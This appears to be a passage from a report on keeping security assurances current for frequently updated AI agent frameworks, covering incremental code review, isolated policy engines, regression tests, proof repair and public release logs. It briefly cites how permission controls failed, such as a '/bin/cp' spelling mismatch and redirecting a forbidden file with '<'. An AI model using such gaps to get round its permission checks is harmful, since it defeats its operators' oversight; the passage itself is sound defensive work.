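If an assessor has examined one version thoroughly, reviewing what changed in the next takes much less work than starting again. Cursor's AI reviewer, Bugbot, can limit a review to what is new since its last one, and an average review takes about 90 seconds. At that speed, reviewing OpenClaw's 34 pull requests one after another would take 51 minutes. However, Bugbot is built to review its users' own code, and some of these changes may be unusually large.

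Bugbot finds an average of 0.62 bugs per review, but this figure does not measure how many it misses. Reviewing only the changed code can miss bugs because a harmless-looking edit can break an assumption elsewhere. For example, a new feature might open files through a function that never calls the permission check, and a reviewer who didn't know about the check wouldn't notice that it was missing. Reviewers therefore need the original threat model and a list of every way the product can open a file, and they probably need to review the whole product again from time to time.

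For closed products, outsiders usually have only the maker's description of the changes. Claude Code's changelog is detailed, but an assessor who relies on it alone would miss a change that Anthropic left out or described badly. The maker could give an assessor confidential access to the source code changes between releases, which would cost far less than a full audit of every release.

### Keeping enforcement in a small component

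A maker can also separate the code that needs assurance from the code that changes often. OpenSSL does this by keeping its validated cryptography in a separate module, which users can load into newer versions of the library. The rest of OpenSSL can then change without another validation.

A framework could do the same with its policy engine, but only if the code that passes actions to the engine also stays correct. The `/bin/cp` problem seems to have been an error in that code, since the program treated two spellings of one command differently. An operating-system sandbox avoids that problem and should need fewer changes. The drawbacks are an initial redesign and some loss of flexibility, and the maker would have to avoid adding exceptions to the small component every week.

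### Repeating tests, builds and proofs automatically

A framework's maker or an outsider can run a fixed set of tests on every version. Such tests are especially good at catching when a protection disappears. A test that used `<` to feed a forbidden file to a command would have shown the reversal in Claude Code 2.1.233 within hours.

The price of testing depends mainly on the number of trials. At a hypothetical 10 cents per trial, 3,000 trials would cost $300 for one version and about $22,000 for 74 versions. A large maker or a group of customers could afford that. However, a maker that sees the same tests every day may fix only the failures they reveal, so assessors should keep some tests secret and add new ones regularly.

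OpenClaw publishes some of what outsiders would need. Each stable release in Releasebot's copy comes with the package's hash, the commit and links to automated test results. The entry for 2026.11.3 also marks one test as "not supplied", so readers can see the gap. The maintainers produce the results themselves, but the code is public, so others could rerun the tests. They could also rebuild each package automatically, as OSS Rebuild does for other projects.

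Proofs are harder to maintain, because a change to the code can invalidate the argument even if the program still works. Checking an existing proof is usually quick, but repairing one can take much longer. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 kernel, reported in 2009 how much work later changes had required. Adding a simple system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week of one person's time to prove. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Verifying it again took about one person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

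AI-written proofs should considerably reduce the work of re-verifying a program after each change. But when a change alters what the program is supposed to do, someone also has to revise the specification and confirm that it still describes what users want. A policy engine whose rules keep the same meaning for years would avoid most of that work.

### Publishing approved measurements

All of these methods produce evidence about one version, and a user or outside service still has to know whether that version is running. An assessor could add each release's measurement to a public log once the release passes its tests and rebuild. The user or service would then accept only measurements listed in the log.

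Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run larger AI models for its devices. It records the measurement of every production release in a public log, and devices send requests only to servers whose software is listed there. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. A listing doesn't show that anyone outside Apple has approved the release, but an independent assessor could add approvals in the same way.

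The assessor would have to add entries almost daily for a framework that releases a new version every 1.2 days, and any delay would leave users waiting for an update. Assessors would also need a way to withdraw approval when someone finds a flaw in an old version. Still, a shop could check the exact version of the framework it was dealing with, which it can't do with a certificate renewed every quarter.
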